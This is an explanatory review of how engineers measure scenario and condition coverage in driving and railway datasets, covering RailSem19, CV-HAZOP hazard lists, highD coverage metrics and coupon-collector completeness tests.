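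They also tested disturbances that a list of weather conditions would not include. Random noise in the railway images, which imitates a poor sensor signal, reduced the mean IoU from about 58% to below 5%, a far larger drop than fog caused. In the traffic-sign study, they added noise designed to make the network classify other signs as stop signs, and it succeeded in 25.82% of cases.

The researchers added a safety monitor that compares the network's internal activity on a new image with its activity on familiar ones and rejects the image if the pattern is new. Among the snowy images that passed the monitor, the false-negative rate was 7.9%. The paper does not report how many images the monitor rejected. If it rejected most of them, the car could recognise few stop signs in snow and would need some other way to stay safe.

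### How much the two studies prove

The drop in fog has at least two possible causes. The model may have had too few foggy training images, or the fog may have hidden parts of the scene, which would reduce even a well-trained model's accuracy. Sahu and Carlan would have had to train a second model with fog and compare the two to separate these causes. Their result does show that the original score of 57.68% was a poor guide to performance in this kind of artificial fog, and that the 99.71% coverage figure did not indicate the problem.

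Artificial fog also only approximates real fog. Researchers use it because real foggy images are scarce. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) attributes the shortage partly to how rare fog is and partly to how hard it is to label what fog obscures. One collection of real foggy road scenes has only 101 labelled images, most in fairly light fog. The 2019 paper also found fewer people and vehicles per image in its own dense-fog collection, because people avoid travelling in such conditions, and adding fog to a clear image does not reproduce that difference.

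Fog also varies widely in density. The synthetic dataset in *Multi-Model Learning for Real-Time Automotive Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding via Domain Adaptation* (2020) has three densities, with attenuation coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. If these are per metre, about 61% of the light from an object 100 metres away gets through the lightest fog and about 14% through the densest. Sahu and Carlan do not give their fog's density, so the paper does not show whether the model failed in haze or only in thick fog.

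Both studies are small, with one model each and no repeated runs. Sahu and Carlan say they used synthetic images because they lacked the resources to collect real ones. They add that more research is needed on whether such images are suitable for testing. They also acknowledge that they selected the railway labels by hand and that a sound coverage figure would need every label relevant to the operational domain.

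Their count also treats a pair as covered if it appears in a single image. In RailSem19, people appear in 6.0% of the images and trucks in 4.6%. If the two occurred independently, only about three of 1,000 test images would show both. That would be enough to cover the pair, but we would learn almost nothing from it about how often the model misses a person near a truck. Sahu and Carlan suggest checking how many images each scenario has and then rebalancing the data.

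### How people draw up the list

It is easy to dismiss a condition like fog in advance, even if its omission seems obvious later. *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020) describes a camera system that detects pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels. The team skipped the scenario coverage count because a tunnel is "a very controlled and constant environment", except near the ends. When they later added noise to the images, the model's confidence fell by 95% on average. They then trained new models, including one that coped better with snow and haze and one that coped better with electronic noise. They chose the second because snow and haze reach only the cameras near the entrance and exit. That may have been sensible, but the paper doesn't estimate which model would prevent more accidents.

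A published ODD taxonomy makes such omissions less likely. For road vehicles, the obvious starting point is ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for automated driving. These taxonomies arrange conditions in a tree, with branches for fixed features such as road type, changing conditions such as weather, and moving objects such as pedestrians. Teams still have to add detail. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) extended a subset of the standard with concepts from their development work. Their version has 232 concepts, including 55 road markings and 12 kinds of weather, even without moving objects.

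Taxonomies of the outside world often omit the vehicle that carries the sensors. In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) found this gap in the six-layer model, a common scheme for describing road scenes, and added categories for the vehicle and its sensors. Trucks and trams can carry cameras higher than cars can, so a model trained on images from cars may perform worse on trucks and trams. Truck drivers also have to watch for low bridges and overhanging branches, which are largely absent from current perception datasets.

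Kroth and colleagues also note that datasets rarely record exact weather. They suggest estimating it afterwards from a weather service, which requires the place and time of each recording. Their comparison of railway datasets lists no satellite positioning for RailSem19, so this would be hard for the RailSem19 images that Sahu and Carlan used.

A plain list of labels also does not record how objects relate to each other. A passenger on a platform fills the same "human" and "rail track" cell as a person standing between the rails. An ontology, a formal vocabulary of objects and their relations, can distinguish "person beside track" from "person on track". A program can then combine the ontology's terms into scenarios that nobody wrote down individually. But if the ontology has no term for fog, the program will never produce a foggy scenario.

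Guide-word analysis is a way to find missing terms. Chemical engineers developed the method, known as HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), in the 1970s. A team takes each part of a system and combines its properties with words such as "no", "more" and "less". For a valve, the team might combine "too much" with "flow" and ask what happens if too much liquid gets through. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives this example and notes that the standard method has no guide words for an automated vehicle's tasks.

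Zendel and Murschitz had worked on this problem before they built RailSem19. Their 2015 paper with colleagues, *CV-HAZOP*, adapted the HAZOP method to computer vision. It followed light from its source through the air, off objects, into the camera and on to the algorithm, and divided this path into seven parts with 52 properties in total. Pairing each property with each of 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. For example, "no" applied to an object's texture suggests a blank wall, where a program that judges distance from two camera views cannot match points between them. "Less" applied to the transparency of the air would make most analysts think of fog.

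Some combinations suggested several hazards and others none, and the final list had 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report in *ERCIM News* that nine experts spent a year on it. Six experts then judged 289 of the hazards relevant to estimating distance with two cameras, indoors and on roads, including in snow, fog and rain. They looked for each of these hazards in three popular datasets, and the percentages below are calculated from their counts.

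| Dataset | Image pairs | Relevant hazards found, of 289 | Hazard coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

RailSem19's 99.7% coverage does not make it a better dataset than KITTI, at 26%, because the two figures were measured against lists made in different ways. The railway list came largely from classes that annotators had already applied to the images. The hazard list used for KITTI came from an analysis of how vision can fail, done before anyone compared the list with the images, so datasets had a real chance of falling short.

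Some evidence suggests that the listed hazards matter. Zendel and colleagues outlined the hazards they found and ran six distance-estimation algorithms on the images. Error rates inside the outlines were 1.05 to 2.23 times those for whole images, while randomly placed patches of the same size had roughly normal error rates. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, Zendel (2017) later applied a tailored checklist to five datasets and again found that images with hazards tended to be more difficult. These tests could only use hazards present in the datasets, so they give no direct evidence about the missing ones.

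According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), the method's success depends greatly on the analysts' ability and on how the team works together, and there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field. Considering too many deviations also makes the number of combinations unmanageable. Each entry starts from one property and one guide word, so a hazard that combines two deviations, such as fog with a low sun, is easier to overlook. The vision checklist is also about what a camera can see, so it would not include a driver who ignores a level-crossing barrier in clear weather.

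Crash records are a better source for events of that kind, because they show how people have been hurt. Kroth and colleagues recommend collecting data at tram crossings because tram accidents often happen where trams meet other traffic. RailSem19 does well here, with more than 1,000 examples of railway crossings. But most crash records concern vehicles with human drivers, who do not rely on a camera to see the track, so the electronic noise that cut the railway model's score to below 5% would probably never appear in them. Records also lag behind new kinds of vehicle and seldom include near misses. Expert workshops can fill some of these gaps, but participants are likely to think first of conditions they have met before.

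### Language models and missing conditions

Language models could help with such brainstorming at low cost. But the measurements published in 2025 and 2026 mostly concern a different task, recognising conditions that people have already listed. For example, Yildiz and colleagues asked their vision-language model for a yes or no on each predefined type of traffic conflict, so it could not propose a new type.

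Ünal and colleagues tested whether general-purpose vision-language models can recognise their 232 concepts without special training. They collected ten images of each concept. Given a plain list of labels, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reached a recall of 0.40. Recall rose to 0.73 when they split the task among five expert roles, such as a weather specialist and a road-sign specialist, and gave each one step-by-step instructions. Asking the model to check its own answers produced a recall of 0.36, slightly lower than with the plain list.

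A model with this level of recall could search RailSem19 for unlabelled foggy images. It would miss some, but finding even a few would help a team that has none. False alarms are a bigger worry because they inflate coverage. Ünal and colleagues did not measure false alarms on these images, which they chose by hand to show each concept clearly, mostly in daylight. They consider the models useful for checking data offline with human oversight, but not reliable enough to monitor driving conditions on board.

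Other researchers have used language models to write test scenarios, which is closer to proposing missing conditions. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey of this work, reports that the results often lack depth and complexity, and that the models often do poorly on situations under-represented in their training data. Those are the situations where a team most needs suggestions. Almost any current model would name fog if asked for bad weather, so a useful test of whether models can find missing conditions would have to be harder. Researchers could remove entries from an expert hazard list and count how many a model restores. The list would have to be unpublished, because a model may have seen a public one in training, such as the CV-HAZOP checklist, which has been available for years.

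## Measuring coverage in German motorway recordings

The railway study started from a list of labels and checked which of them the images contained. Engineers can also check whether the data contains anything the list leaves out. If a lorry sheds its load in a recording and no category fits that event, the list has a gap. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, proposes four measures that cover both kinds of check and tries them on recordings of German motorway traffic.

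They distinguish two types of coverage:

- **Type I:** Do the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the operational design domain (ODD)?
- **Type II:** Do the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects of the driving data?

A dataset can have full Type II coverage and still contain almost nothing that a motorway ODD requires. Suppose an hour of recordings shows a single car on an empty road in sunshine. A list with only the category "driving alone" covers everything in that hour, so Type II coverage is 100%.

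### Traffic seen from a drone

The recordings come from a public dataset called highD. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes how a camera drone hovered beside motorways at six places near Cologne and filmed 16.5 hours of traffic. Software then traced the paths of about 110,000 vehicles. Drivers hardly notice the drone, so they drive as usual, and vehicles cannot hide each other from a camera above them. However, the camera covers only about 420 metres of road. Half of the vehicles are in view for less than 13.6 seconds, and only 5,600 of the more than 11,000 lane changes in the data happen entirely within view.

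De Gelder and colleagues treated almost every vehicle in turn as the "ego vehicle", which stands in for the automated car. They assumed it could detect every other vehicle within 100 metres. A program then searched for ten scenario categories. A category is a qualitative class, such as "cut-in", that contains many concrete instances.

| Scenario category | Scenarios found |
|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead cruises | 102,308 |
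| Vehicle ahead accelerates | 22,296 |
| Vehicle ahead decelerates | 20,351 |
| Ego vehicle approaches a slower vehicle | 5,052 |
| Another vehicle cuts in ahead | 2,992 |
| Vehicle ahead changes lane (cut-out) | 3,069 |
| Ego vehicle changes lane with a vehicle behind in the next lane | 2,156 |
| Ego vehicle merges into an occupied lane | 819 |
| Ego vehicle overtakes | 38,147 |
| Another vehicle overtakes the ego vehicle | 40,307 |

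The total of 237,497 scenarios comes from a smaller number of separate events, so the scenarios are not independent. When one car overtakes another, the manoeuvre can count once from each driver's point of view, which probably explains why the two overtaking figures are so close. One lane change can likewise be a cut-in for one driver and a cut-out for another.

### Counting tags in each category

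For Type I coverage, de Gelder and colleagues attached tags to the scenarios. A tag records one feature, such as "truck" or "vehicle alongside in the left lane". They used 18 tags, which describe the type of nearby vehicles, their starting positions, their speed relative to the ego vehicle, whether they cruise, accelerate or brake, and whether they keep or change lane. Pairing 18 tags with 10 categories gives a table of 180 cells. The formula is:

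tag coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

Here N is the number of scenarios in a cell, n is the number required, and the sum runs over all cells. This is the partial-credit formula from the pedestrian example, applied to pairs of a tag and a category.

The three tags for lateral motion show how it works. If n is 100, each tag can earn up to 1,000 points, 100 from each category. Eight of the ten categories have at least 100 scenarios with each tag and earn full credit. The shortfall comes from the two categories in which the ego vehicle itself changes lane:

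| Tag (what a nearby vehicle does) | Ego changes lane, vehicle behind | Ego merges into occupied lane | Credit from these two | Credit from the other eight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps lane | 2,156 | 819 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Changes lane to the left | 32 | 13 | 45 | 800 | 845 |
| Changes lane to the right | 12 | 15 | 27 | 800 | 827 |

Coverage for these tags is 2,672/3,000, or 89.1%. Without partial credit, as in the conference poster by Buermann, de Gelder and Op den Camp, 26 of the 30 cells qualify and coverage is 86.7%.

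The same calculation for the other tags, using the counts in the paper, gives these results:

| Tags | 10 required | 100 required | 1,000 required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle type (2 tags) | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Starting position (8) | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| Relative speed (2) | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Cruising, accelerating, braking (3) | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Lateral motion (3) | 100% | 89% | 82% |
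| All 18 | 100% | 97% | 88% |

If each cell needs 10 scenarios, every cell is full, because even the emptiest has 12. If each needs 100, nine cells fall short. Eight of them involve the ego vehicle changing lane while another vehicle starts out alongside it or also changes lane. Such scenarios leave little room for error, and they are probably rare because human drivers avoid them. The dataset therefore scores 97% despite a shortage in some of the cells that matter most for avoiding a collision. At the rate found in highD, bringing the emptiest cell up to 100 scenarios would take almost 140 hours of drone recordings, rather than the 16.5 it has.

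Some full cells show less coverage than their labels suggest. A tag applies if any vehicle around the ego vehicle has the feature, even if that vehicle plays no part in the manoeuvre. Of the 2,992 cut-ins, 2,273 (76%) have the tag "truck", although fewer than one in five vehicles in highD is a truck. In most of these, a car presumably cut in while a truck was nearby. A team that needs examples of trucks cutting in cannot tell from the table how many it has. Other cells are full by definition, such as the one for decelerating vehicles in scenarios where the vehicle ahead decelerates.

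### Rain, darkness and slow traffic

None of the 18 tags describes weather or light. Krajewski and colleagues flew the drone only in "sunny and windless weather from 8 AM to 5 PM", which gave them sharp, steady pictures. They made most recordings in winter, and the data contain hardly any motorcycles. The roads have two or three lanes in each direction.

If the ODD includes rain and night driving, the list should have a tag for each. These two tags would add 20 empty cells, and coverage at a requirement of 10 would drop from 100% to 90% (180/200). Krajewski and colleagues wrote that measurements should ideally capture traffic at every time of day and in every environmental condition, and conceded that drones cannot do this.

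The tags also don't record how fast vehicles are driving, only whether another vehicle is much faster or slower than the ego vehicle. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) used highD to derive test scenarios for automated lane-keeping systems, which the United Nations regulation then limited to 60 km/h. It notes that highD contains mainly faster traffic. In the paper by Krajewski and colleagues, the most common average speeds are around 80 km/h for trucks and 120 km/h for cars. A team building a lane-keeping system for traffic jams would still get 100% tag coverage at a requirement of 10, even though most of the scenarios are outside the system's ODD.

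De Gelder and colleagues meant the experiment as an illustration, and they expect a real application to need many more tags and categories. They recommend deriving the tags from the ODD description, for example by using those in ISO 34504, a 2024 standard for categorising driving scenarios. They also suggest scoring environmental conditions and road types separately, so that good results for vehicle positions don't hide a lack of rain. highD would get 0% on a separate score for rain and night.

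Even a careful tag list cannot show which scenarios it omits. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) criticises this limitation, and other researchers approach it with statistical tests.

### Moments and vehicles that fit no category

The three Type II measures look for gaps in the list of categories. The simplest checks every instant in the recordings:

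time coverage = Σ min(n, M) / (n × number of instants)

M is the number of scenarios in progress at a given instant. Scenarios can overlap, for example when the vehicle ahead brakes while another overtakes. If n is 1, the formula gives the share of instants with at least one scenario.

About 75% of instants fell into at least one scenario category on the list. De Gelder and colleagues found that in the remaining 25%, either no other vehicle was present or none was doing anything on the list. Adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" raised coverage to 100%. The measure is meant to reveal types of driving that the list leaves out, as it did here.

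However, the new score is less informative than it looks. The list already had categories for a vehicle ahead that cruises, accelerates or decelerates. With the new category, it includes driving both with and without a vehicle ahead, so it would be surprising if any instant were left uncovered. Even an unusual event, such as a driver swerving around debris on an otherwise empty road, would count as covered because there was no vehicle ahead.

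A second measure checks vehicles instead of instants:

actor coverage = (relevant vehicles that take part in at least one scenario) / (all relevant vehicles)

De Gelder and colleagues drew an imaginary box around the ego vehicle and treated every vehicle that entered it as relevant. They counted a vehicle as taking part in a scenario only if it was a main actor, meaning that the scenario could not occur without it. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, coverage was 100% when the box extended 10 metres forward. It fell below 100% at 15 metres, because in a traffic jam the longer box can include the vehicle two places ahead, which has no role in any scenario category.

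Coverage dropped substantially when they widened the box to include neighbouring lanes. The categories cover vehicles there only during certain manoeuvres, such as overtaking, and never cover vehicles two lanes away. Coverage also dropped when they extended the box backwards, because none of the ten categories covers a vehicle simply following the ego vehicle. Krajewski and colleagues found that tailgating was one of the two main causes of critical manoeuvres in highD, so here the low score reflects a gap that a safety team should probably fill. The vehicle two places ahead may matter too, since a driver who sees it brake can react earlier.

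A vehicle may take part in a scenario when it is far away and then drive right beside the ego vehicle without taking part in any. The fourth measure accounts for this:

actor-over-time coverage = average, over all relevant vehicles, of (time in the box as part of a scenario) / (time in the box)

If a car spends eight seconds in the box and takes part in a scenario for six of them, actor-over-time coverage counts it as 75% covered, whereas actor coverage counts it as fully covered. The two measures gave nearly the same results for vehicles ahead in the same lane, but actor-over-time coverage was generally a little lower for other positions.

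### How choices and errors change the score

The easiest way to get full time coverage is to use broad categories. De Gelder and colleagues point out that "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" together cover every instant of any road recording, but these categories don't describe what the other vehicles do.

Each detailed category adds a column to the tag table, and rare categories have few scenarios to fill it. Measures that raise Type II coverage therefore tend to lower Type I coverage. For example, the category "no leading vehicle" completes time coverage, but no scenario in it can also have the tag "vehicle in the same lane in front". At least one of the new table's 198 cells would then stay empty however much data the team collected, so tag coverage could not exceed 99.5%.

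Other combinations are possible but unlikely. The paper mentions a cut-in on a single-lane road. A team should hesitate to delete this combination from the table, because such a cut-in would be especially dangerous.

The scores also depend on the program that extracts the scenarios. False detections inflate coverage, as wrong image labels do, especially in cells with few scenarios. The ego vehicle changes lane with a vehicle behind it in 2,156 scenarios, but a nearby vehicle also changes lane to the right in only 12 of them. If the program wrongly reported the nearby vehicle's lane change in one scenario out of 200, about 11 of those 12 would be errors. The poster stresses the need to evaluate the extraction program, but the paper gives no error rate for its own.

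The number of cut-ins counted depends on how they are defined, even when the program makes no errors. Krajewski and colleagues extracted 850 cut-ins from the right from highD, while the table by de Gelder and colleagues implies at least 2,000 from the same recordings. The difference may arise partly because Krajewski and colleagues used only lane changes that were entirely in view. If a safety objective required 1,000 cut-ins from the right, highD would fall short by the first count and easily meet the requirement by the second.

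None of these papers states how much coverage is enough. De Gelder and colleagues say that 100% on every measure is not always practical or necessary, and they leave suitable thresholds to future work. Kroth and colleagues advise teams to keep recording until coverage is "adequate", without giving a figure. The question now affects more than individual datasets. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a plan to link Europe's scenario databases so that users can search them together, while a project called SYNERGIES develops measures of coverage and representativeness. Linking the databases would help fill gaps such as rain, but combined counts will mean little if each database defines a cut-in differently. The list of scenarios was also still open in September 2026, when SYNERGIES held a workshop on which ones Europe should prioritise,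 according to CCAM's *Join the SYNERGIES Co-Creation Workshop*.

High coverage also doesn't guarantee "completeness", by which de Gelder and colleagues mean that the recordings describe events in enough detail. For instance, highD was filmed from above, so it does not capture how tall vehicles are. It is therefore incomplete if a system's behaviour depends on the height of the truck ahead. They propose no way to measure completeness.

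### Conditions outside the design domain

Type I coverage compares the data with the ODD rather than with the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions the car may meet. The British standards body BSI (2023) notes that some of those conditions may lie outside the ODD.

If a company designs a motorway system only for dry weather and daylight, the lack of rain in highD does not lower Type I coverage. But a car that leaves Cologne in sunshine can drive into rain half an hour later. If 15% of driving in the area happens in rain, even perfect coverage of the ODD provides no evidence about that 15%.

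*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) states that designers should choose an ODD as close as possible to the conditions the system will meet, and must ensure that the system operates only within it and switches off otherwise. Testing the second requirement takes data from outside the ODD. For example, a car designed only for dry roads has to detect rain to hand control back to the driver, and its developers cannot test this without recordings made in rain, which a tag list based strictly on the ODD would leave out.

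De Gelder and colleagues also say in the 2024 paper that nobody can fully specify the target operational domain, and they treat it as a superset of the ODD. That is usually a reasonable simplification, but an ODD can include conditions that a fleet never encounters, such as snow in Singapore. Data for those conditions raise Type I coverage without making the fleet safer. De Gelder and colleagues leave it to future research to measure how much of the target operational domain an ODD covers.

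### Coverage of a planner's training data

A car could also use coverage while driving to estimate whether its training data contained enough examples of the current situation. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on a trajectory planner, a neural network that plans a car's path. They trained the planner on data from Singapore and tested it on data from Boston, both from the public NuPlan dataset.

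They turned each half-second snapshot of traffic into a graph of lanes, crossings, vehicles and the relations between them. A program then searched each graph for nine patterns, such as "approaches intersection", "on roundabout" and "vehicle driving ahead". Several patterns can occur together, and the combination defines the type of scene. The coverage of a scene s is:

coverage(s) = min(n, c(s)) / n

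Here c(s) is the number of training scenes with the same combination of patterns. The formula is adapted from tag coverage, but it scores one scene at a time instead of the whole dataset. Because difficult scenes may need more examples, the researchers combined it with an estimate of complexity:

competence(s) = coverage(s) × (1 − complexity(s))

Complexity ranges from 0 to 1 and is the average of three components: the variety of things in the scene, the number of obstacles such as traffic cones, and the speed and closeness of other road users. A scene with 80% coverage and a complexity of 0.25 gets a competence score of 0.6.

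If the score is useful, the planner should make larger errors where competence is low. The correlations between the score and four measures of error were in the expected direction but weak, between −0.087 and −0.103. They are statistically significant, but the score accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the errors. The miss rate, the share of cases in which the predicted path ended more than two metres from the real one, even rose between the lowest competence scores and the middle ones. Braat and colleagues conclude that the score aligns with the planner's performance. On these figures, it would be a poor basis for deciding when to trust the planner. The paper gives no separate correlation for coverage, so the contribution of the training counts is unknown.

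The paper gives two explanations for the weak result. A planner can do well in an unfamiliar scene if the right action is simple, such as staying still behind a stopped vehicle. The graphs may also lack features that affect performance. For example, they contain no traffic lights, although two of the nine patterns concern intersections.

The choice of n may have contributed. Braat and colleagues set n to the average number of scenes per combination, more than 2,000 for Singapore, to make the scores comparable. They had no evidence that a planner needs that many examples. The counts also overstate how varied the examples are, because successive snapshots are nearly identical. The Singapore data contain 287 roundabout scenes, which at two per second is less than two and a half minutes of driving.

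About 3% of the Singapore scenes and 2% of the Boston scenes matched none of the nine patterns. In one of them, the car appears to be in a car park. Like the uncovered instants in highD, these scenes reveal gaps in the list of patterns. But a scene can match a pattern and still differ from the training data in an important way. Traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, and none of the nine patterns records the side of the road. If the list had included a pattern for this, every Boston scene would have had a coverage of zero.

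## Testing whether a list of highway scenario categories is complete

Engineers can add "side of the road" to a list of traffic patterns once they know it is missing. For gaps that nobody has noticed, they can ask a narrower statistical question: how common could another scenario category be and still not appear in the data? In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg and colleagues (2025) asked this about highD, the German motorway recordings described above. Without an expert list, they used a neural network to sort the traffic into categories, then calculated how many scenarios a team would have to collect before calling those categories complete.

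### Sorting motorway traffic into clusters

Each scenario in the study is three seconds of traffic around one target vehicle and up to eight neighbours. It gives the position and speed of every vehicle, along and across the road, 25 times a second, for a total of up to 2,700 numbers. A label records whether the target vehicle next keeps its lane, changes to the left or changes to the right. The researchers trained the network on 9,841 scenarios and tested it on another 4,217.

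The network is a type of autoencoder, and it sorts a scenario in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the scenario into 64 numbers.
2. A program compares these with a "codebook", a list of reference entries of 64 numbers each. The closest entry becomes the scenario's category.
3. A decoder tries to reconstruct the vehicles' paths from that entry alone.
4. A small classifier tries to predict the target vehicle's next manoeuvre.

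Training reduces the errors in the last two steps, so scenarios with similar paths and outcomes tend to share an entry. In an earlier version of the method, 11 of 60 entries never received a scenario. Roßberg and colleagues used a variant that moves entries with few or no scenarios towards real ones. This variant used all 64 entries of a small codebook, all 128 of a larger one, and 253 of 256 in the largest.

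The three manoeuvres were the only existing categories compared with the clusters. A cluster's entropy is 0 if all its scenarios lead to the same manoeuvre and 1.585 if all three manoeuvres are equally likely. On the test data, the average entropy was 0.56 with 64 clusters and 0.35 with 253. The earlier method reached 0.39 with 49 clusters, so the new one did better only with its largest codebook. The network predicted the next manoeuvre correctly about 86% of the time with every codebook. Its reconstruction errors were more than ten times as large on the test scenarios as on the training scenarios, which suggests that the clusters fit new traffic much worse than the traffic they came from.

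The paper does not compare the clusters with an expert list, such as the ten categories that de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp used on the same recordings. We therefore don't know whether cut-ins have their own cluster or are spread over twenty clusters. The comparison would be useful because a cluster that matches no expert category could indicate a gap in the expert list.

### The coupon collector's problem

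To decide how much data is enough, Roßberg and colleagues used a method from *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019). The method treats scenario categories like World Cup football stickers. Each sticker is a random draw, some are rarer than others, and the collector wants to know how many draws it takes to get the full set. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem.

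It is easiest to start with a single category. Suppose it accounts for a fraction p of all scenarios. One random scenario belongs to a different category with probability 1 − p, and n independent scenarios all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To see the category at least once with confidence c, a team needs this probability to be no more than 1 − c. Taking logarithms gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

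For a category that makes up one scenario in a thousand (p = 0.001) and a confidence of 95%, n is 2,995. At this confidence, n is close to 3/p when p is small, so a category ten times rarer needs about ten times as much data.

Observing every category in a set takes more scenarios than observing a single category. If there are 20 categories, each with a frequency p of 0.001, the probability that at least one is missing from n scenarios is at most the sum of the 20 separate probabilities, 20 × (1 − p)ⁿ. Keeping this sum, called a union bound, at or below 0.05 requires 5,989 scenarios, only about twice as many as for one category.

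Hauer and colleagues accounted for categories that nobody has seen by adding an imaginary one to the known categories. They gave it a small frequency, scaled the other frequencies down so that the total stayed the same, and simulated random draws until every category had appeared. If a team has collected more scenarios than the simulation required and has found no new category, it can stop looking for categories at least as frequent as the imaginary one.

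In one example from Hauer and colleagues, a team has 45 motorway categories and 50,000 scenarios. To find an imaginary category with a frequency of 0.0001 at 99% confidence, the team needs 46,561 scenarios, so it has enough. For a frequency of 0.00001, it needs 512,982 and must collect more. This example and two of the other three in the paper are invented, while the fourth uses frequencies from American driving data. The number of scenarios needed depends almost entirely on the imaginary category's frequency, which Hauer and colleagues concede is difficult to choose in advance.

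They interpret the first result as a 99% probability that no such category exists, which is a little too strong. The calculation shows that if the category existed, the data would have had a 99% chance of containing it. How likely it is to exist also depends on how plausible it was before anyone collected the data.

### Sample sizes for the clusters

The table compares the formula for a single unseen category with the simulations by Roßberg and colleagues, all at 95% confidence. The simulations require every cluster and the imaginary category to appear. They are random, which may explain why a few results fall slightly below the formula's values.

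| Frequency of the imaginary category | Formula, this category alone | With 64 clusters | With 128 clusters | With 253 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The training set of 9,841 scenarios is large enough for only one of these nine cases, the one with 64 clusters and a frequency of one in a thousand. Adding the test scenarios does not change this.

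The increase from 3,853 to 29,986 in the first row is the paper's main finding. Roßberg and colleagues conclude that more clusters require more data, and that this contradicts Hauer and colleagues. Hauer and colleagues did find that the number of categories made little difference, but only when the imaginary category was rarer than all the known ones. In another of their examples, half of the 30 known categories had frequencies between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and the requirement for an imaginary frequency of 0.001 rose to 46,007.

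Very small clusters probably explain the jump in the same way. A cluster with a single training scenario has an estimated frequency of 1 in 9,841. By the formula, finding such a cluster again takes about 29,500 random draws, close to the 29,986 in the table. But the team has already seen that cluster, so the number of draws needed to see it again is no evidence about unseen ones. However many clusters there are, 2,995 independent scenarios are enough to find an unseen category with a frequency of 1 in 1,000.

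Roßberg and colleagues suggest keeping the number of clusters low to limit the data needed. They also warn that too few clusters would group dissimilar scenarios together, and they found no reliable way to choose the number. A team could pass the test by merging its rarest clusters, without recording more traffic.

Scenario frequencies in the study also differ from those on the motorway. The researchers balanced the data so that the three manoeuvres were about equally common, which means roughly two thirds of the scenarios come just before a lane change. The original recordings contain only about one lane change for every ten vehicles. A cluster of lane-change scenarios is therefore much rarer on the road than in the study, and finding it there would take more data.

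A more basic problem is that this method of sorting cannot produce a new category once training is over. The program assigns every scenario to the closest existing entry, however far away it is. If a lorry shed its load, the program would file the swerving cars under the most similar cluster, perhaps an ordinary lane change. The coupon calculation, however, assumes that someone would notice a new category when it appeared. Hauer and colleagues noticed this problem in the American data, where researchers had mapped everything to six predefined types. A limit on the distance between a scenario and its entry would help, because the program could set aside anything beyond it for a person to inspect.

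### Why 3,000 scenarios can be too few

The formula multiplies (1 − p) by itself n times, which is valid only if the scenarios are independent. Hauer and colleagues state this assumption. Ordinary driving data violate it because each moment resembles the one before. One car could record 2,995 three-second scenarios in about two and a half hours, perhaps all on one road in the same weather. One lane change in highD can also appear in the data several times, as in the earlier scenario counts.

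If scenarios come in runs of ten, and each run belongs to a single category, then 2,995 scenarios contain only about 300 independent observations. The chance of missing a category with a frequency of 0.001 is then 74%, instead of the 5% it would be if all the scenarios were independent. The team would need nearly 30,000 scenarios to reduce that chance to 5%.

For scenarios that depend on location, the number of locations recorded matters more than the number of vehicles. The highD drone filmed at six locations. If a type of scenario occurs at only one motorway location in ten, for example on steep descents, six randomly chosen locations have a 53% chance of all missing it. A team would need 29 locations for a 95% chance of including at least one where it occurs. Hauer and colleagues similarly point out that collecting data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of mountains,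 however long it continues.

Teams can reduce the problem by spreading recordings over many roads, seasons and times of day, and by counting each drive or location as one observation. They have less control over what other drivers do. Kroth and colleagues write that interactions between road users are hard to plan and have to be captured as they occur.

### Saturation curves

A second approach uses the rate at which new data stop adding anything new. Glasmacher, Schuldes and colleagues (2023), in *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently*, tried it on the inD recordings of four intersections. They described each road user by two numbers, its speed on entering the scene and its speed on leaving, and plotted these as a point. They drew an ellipse around every point and counted the area inside as covered, as in the ellipsoid measure described earlier. As they added points, more ellipses overlapped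 and the covered area grew more slowly. They fitted a curve to this growth:

area covered after x scenarios = a × (1 − exp(−b × xᶜ))

Here b and c control the shape of the curve, and a is the ceiling it approaches. The coverage estimate is the area covered so far divided by a. For 13,599 pairs of speeds, the estimate was 81.52%, which suggests that about a fifth of the speed combinations that would eventually appear were still missing.

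The denominator of the completeness estimate is forecast from the same data. Glasmacher and colleagues acknowledge that if a team records only by day, the curve can estimate completeness only for daytime driving. They shuffled the scenarios before fitting the curve to remove patterns in the order of recording. Shuffling makes the curve smoother but hides how much each additional intersection contributed. Those contributions would be a better guide to what a fifth intersection might add.

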